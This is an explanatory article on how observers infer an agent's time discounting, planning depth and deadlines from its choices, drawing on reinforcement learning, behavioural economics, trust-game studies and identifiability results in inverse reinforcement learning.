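# How observers infer an agent's planning horizon and discounting from its behaviour

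## Discounting, planning depth and deadlines

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of outcomes, such as a person, a robot, a trained program or a language model. Agents often face intertemporal choices, between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. How an agent makes these choices gives an observer some evidence of its time horizon, meaning how far ahead it looks when choosing. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces economists' study of such choices back to John Rae's 1834 writing on national saving. Psychologists now study them in experiments, and computer scientists build them into the programs they train. In each field, the observer usually has to infer the time horizon from the agent's actions, perhaps with an accompanying explanation.

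The same short-sighted act can have different causes. Suppose a tenant farmer cuts down a young orchard and sells the wood, although the trees would have earned far more in fruit over the next twenty years. She may put little value on money that arrives in ten years, she may never have worked out what the orchard would earn, or her lease may end in the spring, after which the fruit would belong to someone else. A neighbour who sees only the stumps cannot tell which explanation is right. The cause matters because it determines whether the orchard could have been saved by giving her a longer lease or by showing her what the trees would earn.

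### Rewards and the discount factor

The most exact vocabulary for all this comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A reward is the value an agent receives at one step. A policy is the rule that says which action the agent takes in each situation. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later ones counting for less:

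G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 after one step, 8.1 after two and about 3.5 after ten. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is strictly myopic. An agent that chooses by long-run return is far-sighted.

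Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when the future has no end, which is one reason engineers use it. If every reward is 1, the sum is 1/(1−γ). This number, the effective horizon, is a rough count of the steps that matter. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99, though at γ = 0.99 the first 100 steps carry only about 63% of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction ε of the weight. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, that is 299 steps.

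A low γ need not mean that an agent cares little about the future. Suppose blight has a 10% chance of killing the farmer's orchard each year. On average, a harvest one year away is then worth 0.9 of its full value to her, and a harvest two years away is worth 0.81, just as if she discounted with γ = 0.9. This is why Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to give a later outcome less weight, including uncertainty, and "time preference" only for preferring satisfaction now to satisfaction later.

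### Looking ahead and running out of time

Planning depth is how many steps ahead an agent computes before it acts, regardless of what it values. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* measured it with a mobile phone puzzle. Players had to collect every "gem" on a grid by tracing a path that never passed through the same point twice. Some puzzles could be solved by always heading for the nearest gem, which is a planning depth of 1. In others, doing so led to a dead end, and players had to plan between two and eight gems ahead. Early gems were worth no more than late ones, so a player who got stuck had miscalculated rather than been impatient.

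*Human irrationality* (2021), a study of how a machine might learn people's goals from their mistakes, includes both kinds of short-sightedness among its simulated humans. One simulated human has a lowered γ, and another gives full weight to every reward within h steps and none to later rewards. The two can make the same choice, but they respond differently when a distant reward grows. If h is five, the second will ignore a reward six steps away whatever its size, while an agent with any γ above zero will wait for that reward if it is large enough.

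Researchers do not always distinguish discounting from planning depth. *Approximate planning in spatial search* fits a discount factor γ to people's maze searches and treats it as the measure of how deeply they plan. That may be reasonable for mazes, where people have little reason to prefer an early find for its own sake. When money or health is at stake, the fitted γ could just as well reflect a preference for earlier rewards.

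A deadline is a time after which nothing counts for the agent. The sum in the formula for the return stops at the last step, T, and γ can stay at 1 until then. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. The agent starts in a safe place, where staying put earns nothing. It can jump, which earns 1 point, but it then lands in a trap where it loses 1 point at every later step. The best policy is to wait until the final step and then jump. Anyone who saw only the jump would call it reckless, but the episode ends before the agent loses any points. In another experiment, a simulated one-legged robot had to travel as far as it could in a fixed time. When the program was given the remaining time, it learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward at the end. The researchers call this a "photo finish", and it would have left the robot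 lying on the floor if the run had continued.

A deadline also differs from a shallow look-ahead because the stretch of future that counts gets shorter as the deadline approaches, whereas an agent that computes five steps ahead keeps looking five steps ahead. An observer may therefore be able to tell the two apart by watching for long enough, but not from a single action.

A deadline can determine which option an agent should choose regardless of its time preference, as in one test of language models. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) defines temporal preference as how much an agent's valuation depends on when outcomes occur. It uses "time horizon" more narrowly than usual, for the moment at which someone assesses the results. The test offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and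 sometimes added a deadline. If the deadline is between one and five years away, only the $20,000 can arrive in time, so even a very patient agent should take it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, had a stable preference when the prompt gave no deadline. When there was a deadline, it chose the money that could not arrive in time in 47–53% of cases, largely according to the order in which the options appeared. These errors are not evidence of how patient the model is, because the $20,000 was the right choice at any level of patience. Several larger commercial models chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

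### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Multiplying by the same γ at every step is exponential discounting, or geometric discounting when time comes in steps. Psychologists often write it with a continuous delay. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Time Unpacking Effect on Intertemporal Decision-Making*, set the two standard formulas side by side. In both, V is the present value of an amount A after a delay D:

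Exponential: V = A·e^(−δD)

Hyperbolic: V = A/(1 + kD)

In the exponential formula, δ is a constant rate, and e^(−δ) is equivalent to γ. In the hyperbolic formula, the discount rate k sets the steepness of the curve, and a higher k means less patience. This curve falls steeply at first and slowly later.

Exponential and hyperbolic discounters can choose differently when both rewards are delayed by the same amount. In the standard example, given by Frederick and colleagues, someone may prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. An exponential discounter cannot hold both preferences, because the extra day multiplies the value of the larger sum by the same factor whenever it comes. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 per day can hold both. Tomorrow's $110 is worth $91.67 now, less than the $100 available immediately, but $110 in 31 days is worth $15.28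 now, more than the $14.29 that $100 in 30 days is worth.

Someone with these preferences who keeps the same discount curve will plan to wait for the $110 but take the $100 when the day comes. Changing a plan only because a reward has come closer is called time inconsistency. The economist Robert Strotz proved in 1955 that geometric discounting is the only kind that avoids it, among discount functions that depend only on the delay from the present. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) restates his result for agents that act in discrete steps.

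The evidence that people discount hyperbolically is weaker than it first looks. In a 1981 experiment by the economist Richard Thaler, which Frederick and colleagues review, the median respondent wanted $20 in a month, $50 in a year or $100 in ten years in place of $15 now. The implied annual discount rate falls with the delay, from 345% to 120% to 19%. Hyperbolic discounting also predicts that people who prefer a larger, later reward will switch to a smaller, earlier one as it gets close. But most experiments on this switch ask about near and distant dates in one sitting, and researchers then assume that the same people would change their minds as time passed. In *Four days later in Cincinnati*, Read and Frederick asked people again later, and found that shifts towards patience were as common as shifts towards impatience.

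More basically, much of what looks like a special attachment to the present, at least with money, seems to be difficulty with repeated multiplication. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) gave people ordinary questions about delayed money alongside "atemporal mirrors" of them. A mirror might ask for the value of $50 "shrunk" twelve times by 4%, with the result payable at once. These questions have a correct answer, so any departure from the exponential curve is a mistake. People still produced the hyperbolic pattern, to a similar degree as with real delays. Those who made larger errors in the mirrors also tended to look more hyperbolic when the delays were real (a correlation of 0.34), and people who felt sure of their choices discounted almost exponentially.

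### One choice and one threshold

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) built an environment that cleanly separates myopic from far-sighted policies. At every step the agent chooses between an action that gives 4 points immediately and one that gives nothing until the agent has taken it six times in a row, and then gives 1,000. Over 200 steps, always taking the 4 points earns 792 in total, while always waiting earns 33,000. The agent had an exact model of the environment, so ignorance could not explain its choices. It chose actions by sampling possible futures up to ten steps ahead.

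The researchers ran it with γ from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. We can roughly estimate what to expect around the middle of that range by comparing a prize six steps away with an endless run of 4s.

| γ | Prize of 1,000, discounted six steps | Endless run of 4s | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.1 | 6.7 | took 4 points every time (total 792) |
| 0.5 | 15.6 | 8.0 | switched erratically between the policies |
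| 0.6 | 46.7 | 10.0 | waited every time (total 33,000) |

The agent behaved the same way at every setting of γ up to 0.4, and the same way at every setting from 0.6 upwards. By the rough calculation, the break-even point is near 0.44. An observer who sees the agent take the 4 points can conclude only that γ is probably below 0.44, because 0.1 and 0.4 produce the same 792. Similarly, seeing the agent wait a hundred times would not help to tell 0.6 from 1.0. A single choice shows only which side of a threshold γ lies on, and the threshold depends on the offer. Raising the prize to 100,000, for example, lowers the break-even point to about 0.19. Narrowing γ down therefore takes a range of offers with different thresholds, which Bayesian inference methods exploit.

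The effective horizon is a poor predictor of how long the agent will wait here. At γ = 0.6 it is 2.5 steps, but the agent waits six because the prize is so much larger than the alternative.

The erratic behaviour at γ = 0.5 is a computing failure. Waiting was worth about twice as much, but the gap was under 8 points in a search that had to handle rewards of up to 1,000, and Lamont and colleagues attribute the wavering to inaccurate sampling. They also note that the search must reach at least seven steps ahead to find the prize. An agent with a shallower search, or one whose time ran out after five steps, would take the 4 points even at γ = 1, and its actions would be the same as those of an agent that cares nothing for later rewards.

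In the conference version of the work, Lamont and colleagues found that, with hyperbolic discounting, the agent waited for the prize when its discount rate was below 1.8 per step and took the 4 points at 1.8 and above. At exactly 1.8, it planned to take the 4 points once more and then go for the prize. It made the same plan again at every step, so it kept taking the 4 points and never went for the prize. Its actions matched those of an agent that never planned to wait, and the researchers could tell the two apart only because they could read the plan.

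An agent's patience can also change over time. With a discount function whose effective horizon grew, the agent took the 4 points for about the first hundred steps, then sometimes waited for the prize, and eventually waited every time. An observer who stopped watching halfway through would have concluded that it was myopic.

### The discount factor in training and the patience of the finished agent

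Even when engineers chose a trained program's γ themselves, observers may still have something to infer, because the γ in a training script is often a technical setting. *XQCfD* (2026), a method for training simulated robots faster, computes γ from the length of the task so that the effective horizon is one fifth of the episode, keeping γ between 0.95 and 0.995. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) points out that many simulated-robot tasks last 1,000 steps, while the usual γ of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100. The engineers want a good score over all 1,000 steps, but they discount because it helps the program learn. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) trained agents at various values of γ from 0.9 to 1 and judged them all on their undiscounted total reward. Above 0.99, learning became unstable and scores fell. Scores also fell at lower values, because the agents planned for too short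 a horizon.

Language models, by contrast, are usually trained without discounting. In reinforcement learning, each step is a token (a word or fragment of a word), and every answer ends, so the sum of rewards stays finite without a discount. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore sets γ = 1, which makes a reward count the same wherever it falls in the answer. This setting applies to token positions, not to the dates discussed in the text, so the model can still prefer money today to money next year. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on choices about delayed outcomes and found that its answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve and fitted an exponential one poorly.

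An agent can also act with more foresight than its discount factor implies. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, trained agents with γ = 0, so only the present reward should have mattered. At each step an agent could "cooperate" with its future self, which lowered its reward by half a point immediately and raised it by one point at the next step. With a simple learning algorithm, agents almost never cooperated, as γ = 0 would suggest. When the researchers added an outer process that periodically replaced the worst-performing agents with copies of the best, many agents learned to cooperate.

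Part of the explanation is that the outer process selected for performance over a longer period than any single agent was optimising for. But a different algorithm, Q-learning, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs with γ = 0 and no outer process. It mostly repeated its previous action, so cooperation tended to follow cooperation, and the algorithm wrongly credited the current action with points from the previous one. Those agents therefore behaved like patient ones even though they put no value on the next step.

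## Working backwards from actions to a time horizon

To narrow down an agent's discount factor, an observer has to combine evidence from several choices and allow for the agent sometimes choosing badly. Observers usually do both with inverse planning, which means inferring an agent's goals, beliefs or time preferences by working out which ones would have produced the observed actions.

### From choices to probabilities

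*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a compact recipe for inferring what someone wants and believes. The recipe carries over to a discount factor:

1. List the candidate agents, for instance one with γ = 0.8 and one with γ = 0.9, and give each a prior probability.
2. For each candidate, calculate how likely it would be to act as the real agent did.
3. Multiply this likelihood by the candidate's prior probability.
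4. Divide each result by the total, so that the answers add up to 1. These are the posterior probabilities.

Calculating the likelihood takes a rule for how agents make mistakes. Most researchers use the softmax rule, under which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible:

P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) / Σ e^(βQ(b))

Here Q(a) is the return the agent expects from action a, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The softmax weight β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at very high β it almost always picks the action with the highest Q.

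Suppose an agent can take 10 points now or wait for 20. It waits when the delay is 5 steps, but takes the 10 when the delay is 10 steps. If the agent never makes mistakes, the first choice means that 20γ⁵ is more than 10, so the discount factor γ is above 0.871. The second means that 20γ¹⁰ is less than 10, so γ is below 0.933. The two choices fit every value in this range equally well.

That is too strict for a real agent, because one slip could rule out the true value for good. With softmax, the evidence counts by degrees. Take three candidates with equal priors and a softmax weight of 0.5:

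| γ | Chance of waiting 5 steps | Chance of refusing to wait 10 | Both together | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.149 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.583 | 0.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.017 | 0.02 |

Only γ = 0.9 makes both choices likely. The agent with γ = 0.8 would rarely have waited 5 steps, because the 20 points are worth only 6.55 to it after that delay. The agent with γ = 0.99 would almost never have refused to wait 10 steps, because the 20 points would still be worth 18.09 to it.

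The posterior covers only the candidates on the list. An observer who had listed only 0.8 and 0.99 would end up about 90% sure of 0.8, a value that the error-free calculation rules out. The posterior also depends on the softmax weight β. If the agent is more erratic, with β = 0.1, the same two choices give posteriors of 0.35, 0.38 and 0.27, which are close to the equal priors. The calculation also assumes that the agent wants points and values 20 points exactly twice as much as 10.

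### Which choices teach the most

This observer would learn almost nothing from some offers. If the agent could have 20 points after one step, it would wait at least 95% of the time under any of the three candidate values of γ. Seeing it wait would lower the probability of γ = 0.8 only from 0.20 to 0.19. Seeing it refuse to wait would be more informative, but the observer should expect that only about 2% of the time.

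Repeating the five-step offer is much more useful, because its break-even point of 0.871 lies between 0.8 and 0.9. The probability of γ = 0.8 falls to 0.05 if the agent waits again and rises to 0.43 if it takes the 10 points, and both choices are quite likely.

A standard measure from statistics, Fisher information, makes this exact. For one choice between waiting and not waiting, the information about γ is

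β² · p(1 − p) · (dV/dγ)²

where p is the chance of waiting and V is the discounted value of the delayed reward. The middle term is largest when p is one half, which is when the agent is indifferent. The last term is the sensitivity of the reward's value to γ, which tends to be low for very short delays. At γ = 0.9, the five-step offer carries about 125 times as much information as the one-step offer. Roughly half of that advantage, in multiplicative terms, comes from being closer to indifference, and the rest from the longer delay.

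*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) presents a method for inferring an agent's discount function from the moments at which it switches from one action to another. At each switch, the agent must be indifferent between the two actions, which gives an equation that its discount function has to satisfy. The method searches for the function that comes closest to satisfying all of these equations.

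The researchers tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent could spend its income at once or bank it to earn interest, without knowing how likely the task was to end at any moment. It spent at first, and began to invest once it had survived long enough for the risk to seem low. Even after the researchers added noise to the switching times, the mismatch was small near the true settings of the discount function. But the method needs the exact reward function, a model of the environment and the general shape of the discount curve, and it assumes that the agent acts optimally.

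### Planning depth in a game of trust

The same method can estimate planning depth if the candidates differ in how many steps ahead they compute. The best-developed example is a ten-round game for two people. In each round, an "investor" receives 20 units of money and sends any part of it to a "trustee". The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee returns as much of it as she likes.

A trustee who plans many rounds ahead has a reason to be generous early on, because generosity keeps the investments coming, and then to keep more for herself near the end. One who plans only two rounds ahead is tempted to start keeping more too soon. An observer can therefore treat the round in which a trustee starts keeping more as a clue to how far ahead she plans.

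In *Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought*, Xiang, Ray and colleagues (2012) fitted a model to 195 pairs of players, but assumed that everyone looked just one round beyond the current one. They estimated "depth of thought", meaning whether a player considers what her partner thinks of her, what the partner thinks she thinks, and so on. This is separate from planning depth. An investor can in principle see through a partner's tricks and still lose to them because she doesn't look far enough ahead.

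*Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2018; first appeared in 2015) estimates planning depth. Its candidates look 0, 2 or 7 rounds ahead, values chosen because looking 1 to 3 rounds ahead produces much the same play as looking 2 ahead, and looking 4 to 9 ahead much the same as 7. It sets γ to 1, which removes discounting, and no candidate plans beyond the tenth round, so the deadline is known. Planning depth is therefore the only kind of time horizon that can vary. The drawback is that a player who cared less about later rounds would look like a shallow planner.

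For each candidate, the algorithm goes through the game round by round:

1. It draws a possible type of partner from the player's current beliefs.
2. It simulates the coming rounds up to the candidate's planning depth, including the partner's replies.
3. After thousands of such simulations, it averages the results to get a value for each of five possible moves.
4. It turns these values into probabilities with the softmax rule, using a weight of one third, and notes the probability of the move the player actually made.

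Multiplying those probabilities over the ten rounds gives the candidate's likelihood. The researchers then pick the combination of settings for the two players that makes the whole game most likely. With equal priors, this means choosing the candidate with the highest posterior probability and ignoring how probable the others are.

The candidates also differ in depth of thought and in what they want. Each values her own money, minus a guilt penalty whenever she ends a round with more than her partner. The guilt setting is 0, 0.4 or 1. An observer using this model has to assume that guilt of this form explains why people share, and that each player believes her partner plans as far ahead as she does.

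To check whether ten rounds are enough, Hula and colleagues simulated 2,025 games with known settings and tried to recover those settings. They recovered guilt very reliably. The largest error was in planning depth. Investors who planned seven rounds ahead were often misclassified as planning two ahead when they had played against a trustee with a depth of two. Long-range planning brings no advantage against such an impulsive partner, so both kinds of investor make the same moves. The opposite mistake hardly arose for trustees, who mostly react to what they receive.

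The researchers then fitted the model to the 195 real pairs. It gave the actual moves a geometric mean probability of about 31%, compared with 20% for a random guess among five moves. All the investors were healthy volunteers, but their estimated planning depth was lower when the trustee had borderline personality disorder, a condition that often involves unstable relationships. It was also lower with healthy trustees who shared those patients' poorer background. These investors may have stopped planning far ahead because their partners were erratic, or they may have planned as far ahead as anyone while their partners' play hid it. The simulations show that the estimated depth would fall in both cases.

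An estimate of planning depth also depends on which other explanations for a move the model includes. Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2017) found in *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* that the earlier model, with somewhat different ranges of settings, overestimated by about 40% how much investors would entrust to partners with the disorder. It also had trouble reproducing sudden breakdowns in cooperation. One investor sent nothing after each of two poor returns, but simulations fitted to that investor did the same only 11% and 13.5% of the time.

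The researchers added risk aversion to the model, along with a state of irritation in which a player stops looking ahead or feeling guilt. The simulated investor then stopped sending money in half of the runs. In this model, a far-sighted player who is annoyed can act like a myopic one for a few rounds. The researchers admit some discomfort with using seven settings to explain ten choices per person, although they could broadly recover the settings from simulated games.

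### How much an agent computes

Counting the steps an agent plans ahead suits games with rounds, but in other tasks it is more natural to measure how much computation the agent uses before it acts. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) estimate that amount along with the agent's goals in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*.

One example is an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find, but goes for the blue one in a harder maze, where finding the orange star takes more searching. A limit on the agent's search explains the change. Its preferences and discounting cannot, because the best route to the orange star is equally long in both mazes. Adding softmax noise cannot explain it either, because the noise depends on what each option is worth and not on how hard that is to work out.

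The method requires an "anytime" algorithm, meaning one that can stop after any number of steps and still give an answer. The modeller assumes that an agent draws a budget of steps from its own distribution, runs the algorithm for that many steps and acts on the result. Fitting the model means finding the rewards and the distribution of budgets that together make the observed actions most likely. The algorithm doesn't have to start afresh for each possible budget, because a search of 20 steps also produces the answers for 1 to 19 steps. Trying all 20 budgets therefore takes about as long as trying the largest.

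Jacob and colleagues tested the method in three settings. The first was a set of artificial mazes with five exits, where simulated agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The method recovered these depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' moves. A model that attributed all mistakes to noise predicted 20%, and its noise estimates did not distinguish the five agents at all. The test was easy in one respect, because the simulated agents used exactly the search procedure that the method assumed.

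With people, the gains in prediction were small. For chess, the researchers used a common search algorithm that grows a tree of possible continuations, and they defined the budget as the number of positions the algorithm adds to the tree. Estimating a separate range of budgets for each level of playing strength predicted 44.17% of moves, compared with 43.64% when everyone had the same fixed budget. The estimates still look sensible, since they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move.

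The remaining test used a game in which one player describes a colour and the other picks it out from three. Here the budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about how the listener would understand a word. The weakest pairs of players seemed to do no such reasoning, while stronger ones did some. But when the researchers grouped the games by difficulty, the method predicted the intended colour slightly less accurately than a model with no such reasoning (82.7% against 83.3%).

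The budget is a planning depth only in the mazes. A chess player who examines 100 positions may be following one line a long way or comparing many replies to the next move, and in the colour game the budget has nothing to do with the future. The method also assumes that everyone in the data has the same goals. That is reasonable for chess players, who nearly all want to win, but much less so for people deciding how much to save.

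### Agents that plan as they go

People usually plan only part of the way, act, and then plan again. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for inferring the goals of such agents. It assumes that the agent searches until it reaches a randomly drawn limit, carries out the resulting partial plan, and then searches again. The observer keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that fit the agent's moves. The observer extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it or departs from it.

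In one puzzle, an agent has to unlock doors to reach one of three gems, and each key works only once. In one run, it uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, without noticing that it will need two more keys from elsewhere. It never gets the gem. The method still identifies the blue gem as the goal, because an agent that plans only a short way ahead would make this mistake. An observer who expected good planning might have decided that the agent did not want the blue gem.

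The researchers compared the new method with a standard one, which assumes that the agent knows the best route to every goal and sometimes slips. Eight people watched ten runs of the puzzle and judged which gem the agent was after. The new method's probabilities correlated with the average human judgement at 0.89, and the standard method's at 0.51. For example, when the agent turned back for a second key, people revised their judgements of its goal and the new method's probabilities also shifted, while the standard method mostly treated the turn as noise.

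Three quarters of the way through each run, the new method ranked the true goal first in 67% to 91% of cases, depending on which of four types of puzzle was used. It also identified the goals of five human players fairly well (79% and 73% in the two puzzles they tried). But it had to choose from a list of 3 to 20 possible goals. The researchers also fixed the typical search budget in advance, so the method uses an assumption about planning to infer the goal and does not measure how far ahead a given person plans.

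A person's planning depth may also change with the situation. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) try to track these changes from moment to moment in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function from behaviour. Their method learns a single reward function and several policies, each of which adds up rewards over a different number of steps. It then estimates which mixture of these policies best matches what people do in each situation.

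The researchers applied the method to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people driving on a simulated motorway. It predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers', while a standard method with unlimited look-ahead predicted 54.9% and 62.9%. Accuracy fell to 61.7% and 67.5% when they kept the mixture of depths fixed within each attempt, so letting it vary helped. Near a vehicle, the estimated depth fell for pedestrians and rose for drivers.

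There are reasons not to read these depths too literally. A program that copied people's actions, without rewards or planning, predicted those actions better than any of these models (68.9% and 79.4%). Each policy also includes a learned estimate of the rewards beyond its last step, so even a "shallow" policy takes later rewards into account, though only roughly. When Kim and colleagues retrained the driving model from different random starting points, their measure of how much each driver's depth changed near a vehicle agreed only weakly between runs (0.17 to 0.28). For pedestrians, a test on simulated behaviour recovered the order of individuals well (correlation 0.90), but that test kept the policies fixed rather than retraining them.

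### What the observer has to know about goals

All these methods restrict what the agent might want. The worked example and the switching method take the rewards as known, the trust game allows three levels of guilt, and the goal-finding method starts from a short list of possible goals. The restriction is necessary because an unusual goal can lead to the same behaviour as an unusual time horizon.

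If several agents want the same thing, the observer can assume less. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, consider experts who share one unknown reward function but discount it differently. They mention doctors deciding how quickly to take a patient off a ventilator, where a more aggressive approach would imply a lower γ. They aim to find one reward function, and one γ per expert, under which each expert's actions are optimal.

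A simple version of the search can fail by giving the same γ to experts who behave differently. Yao and colleagues therefore look for situations in which the experts' choices differ, and make each expert's own choice score higher than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. In their experiments with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors could explain everyone's behaviour. That is encouraging, but it depends on the assumption that the experts share a reward. If the aggressive doctor is more worried about infections from the ventilator, that worry will appear in the results as impatience.

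If an observer can interfere with the agent, *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes blocking one of the agent's later actions and checking which earlier decisions change. If a driver leaves the main road early only because of a bridge 20 minutes further on, closing the bridge should change the earlier turn. The time between the two decisions indicates how far ahead the driver was planning. The researchers closed roads in a realistic traffic simulator to estimate the planning horizon behind the drivers' combined route choices. The approach works for any kind of planner, even one whose inner workings are hidden, but the observer has to be able to close the road, and the driver has to know about the closure before reaching the turn.

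## Why one behaviour can fit many time horizons

If an observer places no restriction on what an agent wants, the agent's actions are compatible with almost any time horizon. Suppose again that an agent can take 10 points now or wait five steps for a prize, and it waits. It may have γ = 0.9 and value the prize at 20 points, or it may have γ = 0.8 and value the prize at 36. Waiting is worth about 11.8 points in both cases, because 20 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 36 × 0.8⁵.

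### Rewards, risks and shallow search

The table shows how much waiting is worth to each of five agents, for the original offer and three variations. An agent waits if this value is above 10.

| Agent | Prize 5 steps away | 6 steps away | 4 steps away | 5 steps away, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, values prize at 20 | 11.8 | 10.6 | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| γ = 0.8, values prize at 36 | 11.8 | 9.4 | 14.7 | 11.8 |
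| γ = 1, values prize at 20, expects a 10% risk of losing it at each step | 11.8 | 10.6 | 13.1 | 20 |
| γ = 0.8, values prize at 20 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| γ = 1, values prize at 20, looks 4 steps ahead | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Under the original offer, the first three agents wait and the other two take the 10 points. Lengthening the delay to six steps would distinguish the agent with γ = 0.9 from the one that values the prize at 36, because the first would still wait and the second would take the 10 points. A bigger prize would not distinguish them, because doubling the prize doubles the value of waiting for both.

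Changing the delay can't separate the agent with γ = 0.9 from the one that expects a 10% risk per step, because their values match at every delay. The observer has to change the risk instead. If the prize is guaranteed and the agent believes the guarantee, the discounter will prefer an immediate 15 points, while the agent that only expected a risk will wait for the prize. Without a guarantee, an agent with γ = 0.95 that expects a risk of about 5% per step also behaves almost exactly like both of them.

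An agent that looks four steps ahead doesn't see a prize at step five, so it takes the 10 points, as an impatient agent would. Moving the prize one step closer raises the value of waiting from 0 to 20 for this agent, but only from 6.6 to 8.2 for the impatient one. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats a search limit as a kind of discount function, which leads to a harder case. An agent that sees the whole future but gives full weight to the next four steps and none to later ones will make the same choices as the four-step planner, whatever the rewards and delays. The observer could still try pointing out the prize, which may change the choice of an agent that hadn't seen it.

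### A myopic copy of any far-sighted agent

Even observing everything an agent does may not be enough to infer its planning horizon. For any far-sighted agent, there is provably a fully myopic agent that acts identically in every situation.

Let r(s, a) be the far-sighted agent's reward for taking action a in situation s. Its long-run value for that action is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next situation, V(s′) is the value of the best action there, and E averages over the situations that might come next. The agent picks the action with the highest Q.

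A second agent has γ = 0 and a different reward function, r₀(s, a) = Q(s, a). This agent ignores everything after the current step, so it values each action at its immediate reward, Q(s, a). Both agents therefore put the same value on every action in every situation, and they make the same choices. If they slip according to the softmax rule, they also slip equally often. An observer who watches them in the same environment will never tell them apart.

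Copies with other discount factors exist too. For any γ′ below 1, the reward function

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + (γ − γ′)·E[V(s′)]

produces the same behaviour as the original agent, because the added term makes up for the change in the weight on the future.

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 is five steps from a prize of 20 and can leave with 10 points at any step. The value of waiting rises as the agent gets closer, from 11.8 to 13.1, 14.6, 16.2 and finally 18. The myopic copy receives these amounts as immediate rewards for waiting, so it also waits until it reaches the prize. Someone who enjoys looking forward to a holiday more and more as the date approaches has rewards of this kind.

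An observer can tell the two agents apart by changing the environment. If she removes the prize and tells both agents, the far-sighted one recalculates and leaves with 10 points. The myopic copy still gets 11.8 for waiting, so it stays. But this test only works if removing the prize doesn't change the copy's reward for waiting. If the copy is rewarded for waiting only when there is a prize, it will leave too, and the observer still won't be able to tell which agent is which.

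### How much the actions leave open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions fit the behaviour of an agent that chooses by the softmax rule. They assume the observer knows the agent's discount factor, the chance of every action in every situation and the chance of every outcome. Even then, the observer can assign any long-run values to the situations, and exactly one reward function will produce both those values and the observed behaviour. The myopic copy is the special case in which the observer assumes γ = 0 and uses the far-sighted agent's own long-run values.

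An observer watching an agent choose among 5 actions in each of 10 situations has 50 unknown rewards to infer. The probabilities of the five actions must add up to 1, so each situation supplies only four independent facts, or 40 in total. That leaves 10 numbers free, one for each situation. Cao and colleagues ran a test of this size with γ = 0.95. From six random starting points, their program found wrong rewards that reproduced the agent's behaviour almost perfectly.

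These errors do no harm if the aim is only to imitate the agent in its current environment, but they matter if the aim is to predict what it will do after a change, such as a new law or a new road. Cao and colleagues also point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly assume the agent is myopic, which could make their predictions unreliable after such changes.

### Adding a second horizon

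Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can recover the rewards if she sees the same reward function at work under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. The intuition is that the immediate part of each action's value stays the same while the future part changes, so a comparison can separate them. The theorem has these conditions:

- Both agents have the same rewards and choose by the softmax rule, with a known weight.
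- The observer knows both discount factors, both policies and how actions lead to outcomes.
- The two problems are "value-distinguishing".

The last condition is that the observer cannot meaningfully change the values she was free to choose for situations, for both agents at once, and still explain both agents' behaviour with a single reward function. The condition fails if actions have no effect on what happens next, because choices then carry no information about the future. It usually holds if different actions lead to sufficiently different outcomes.

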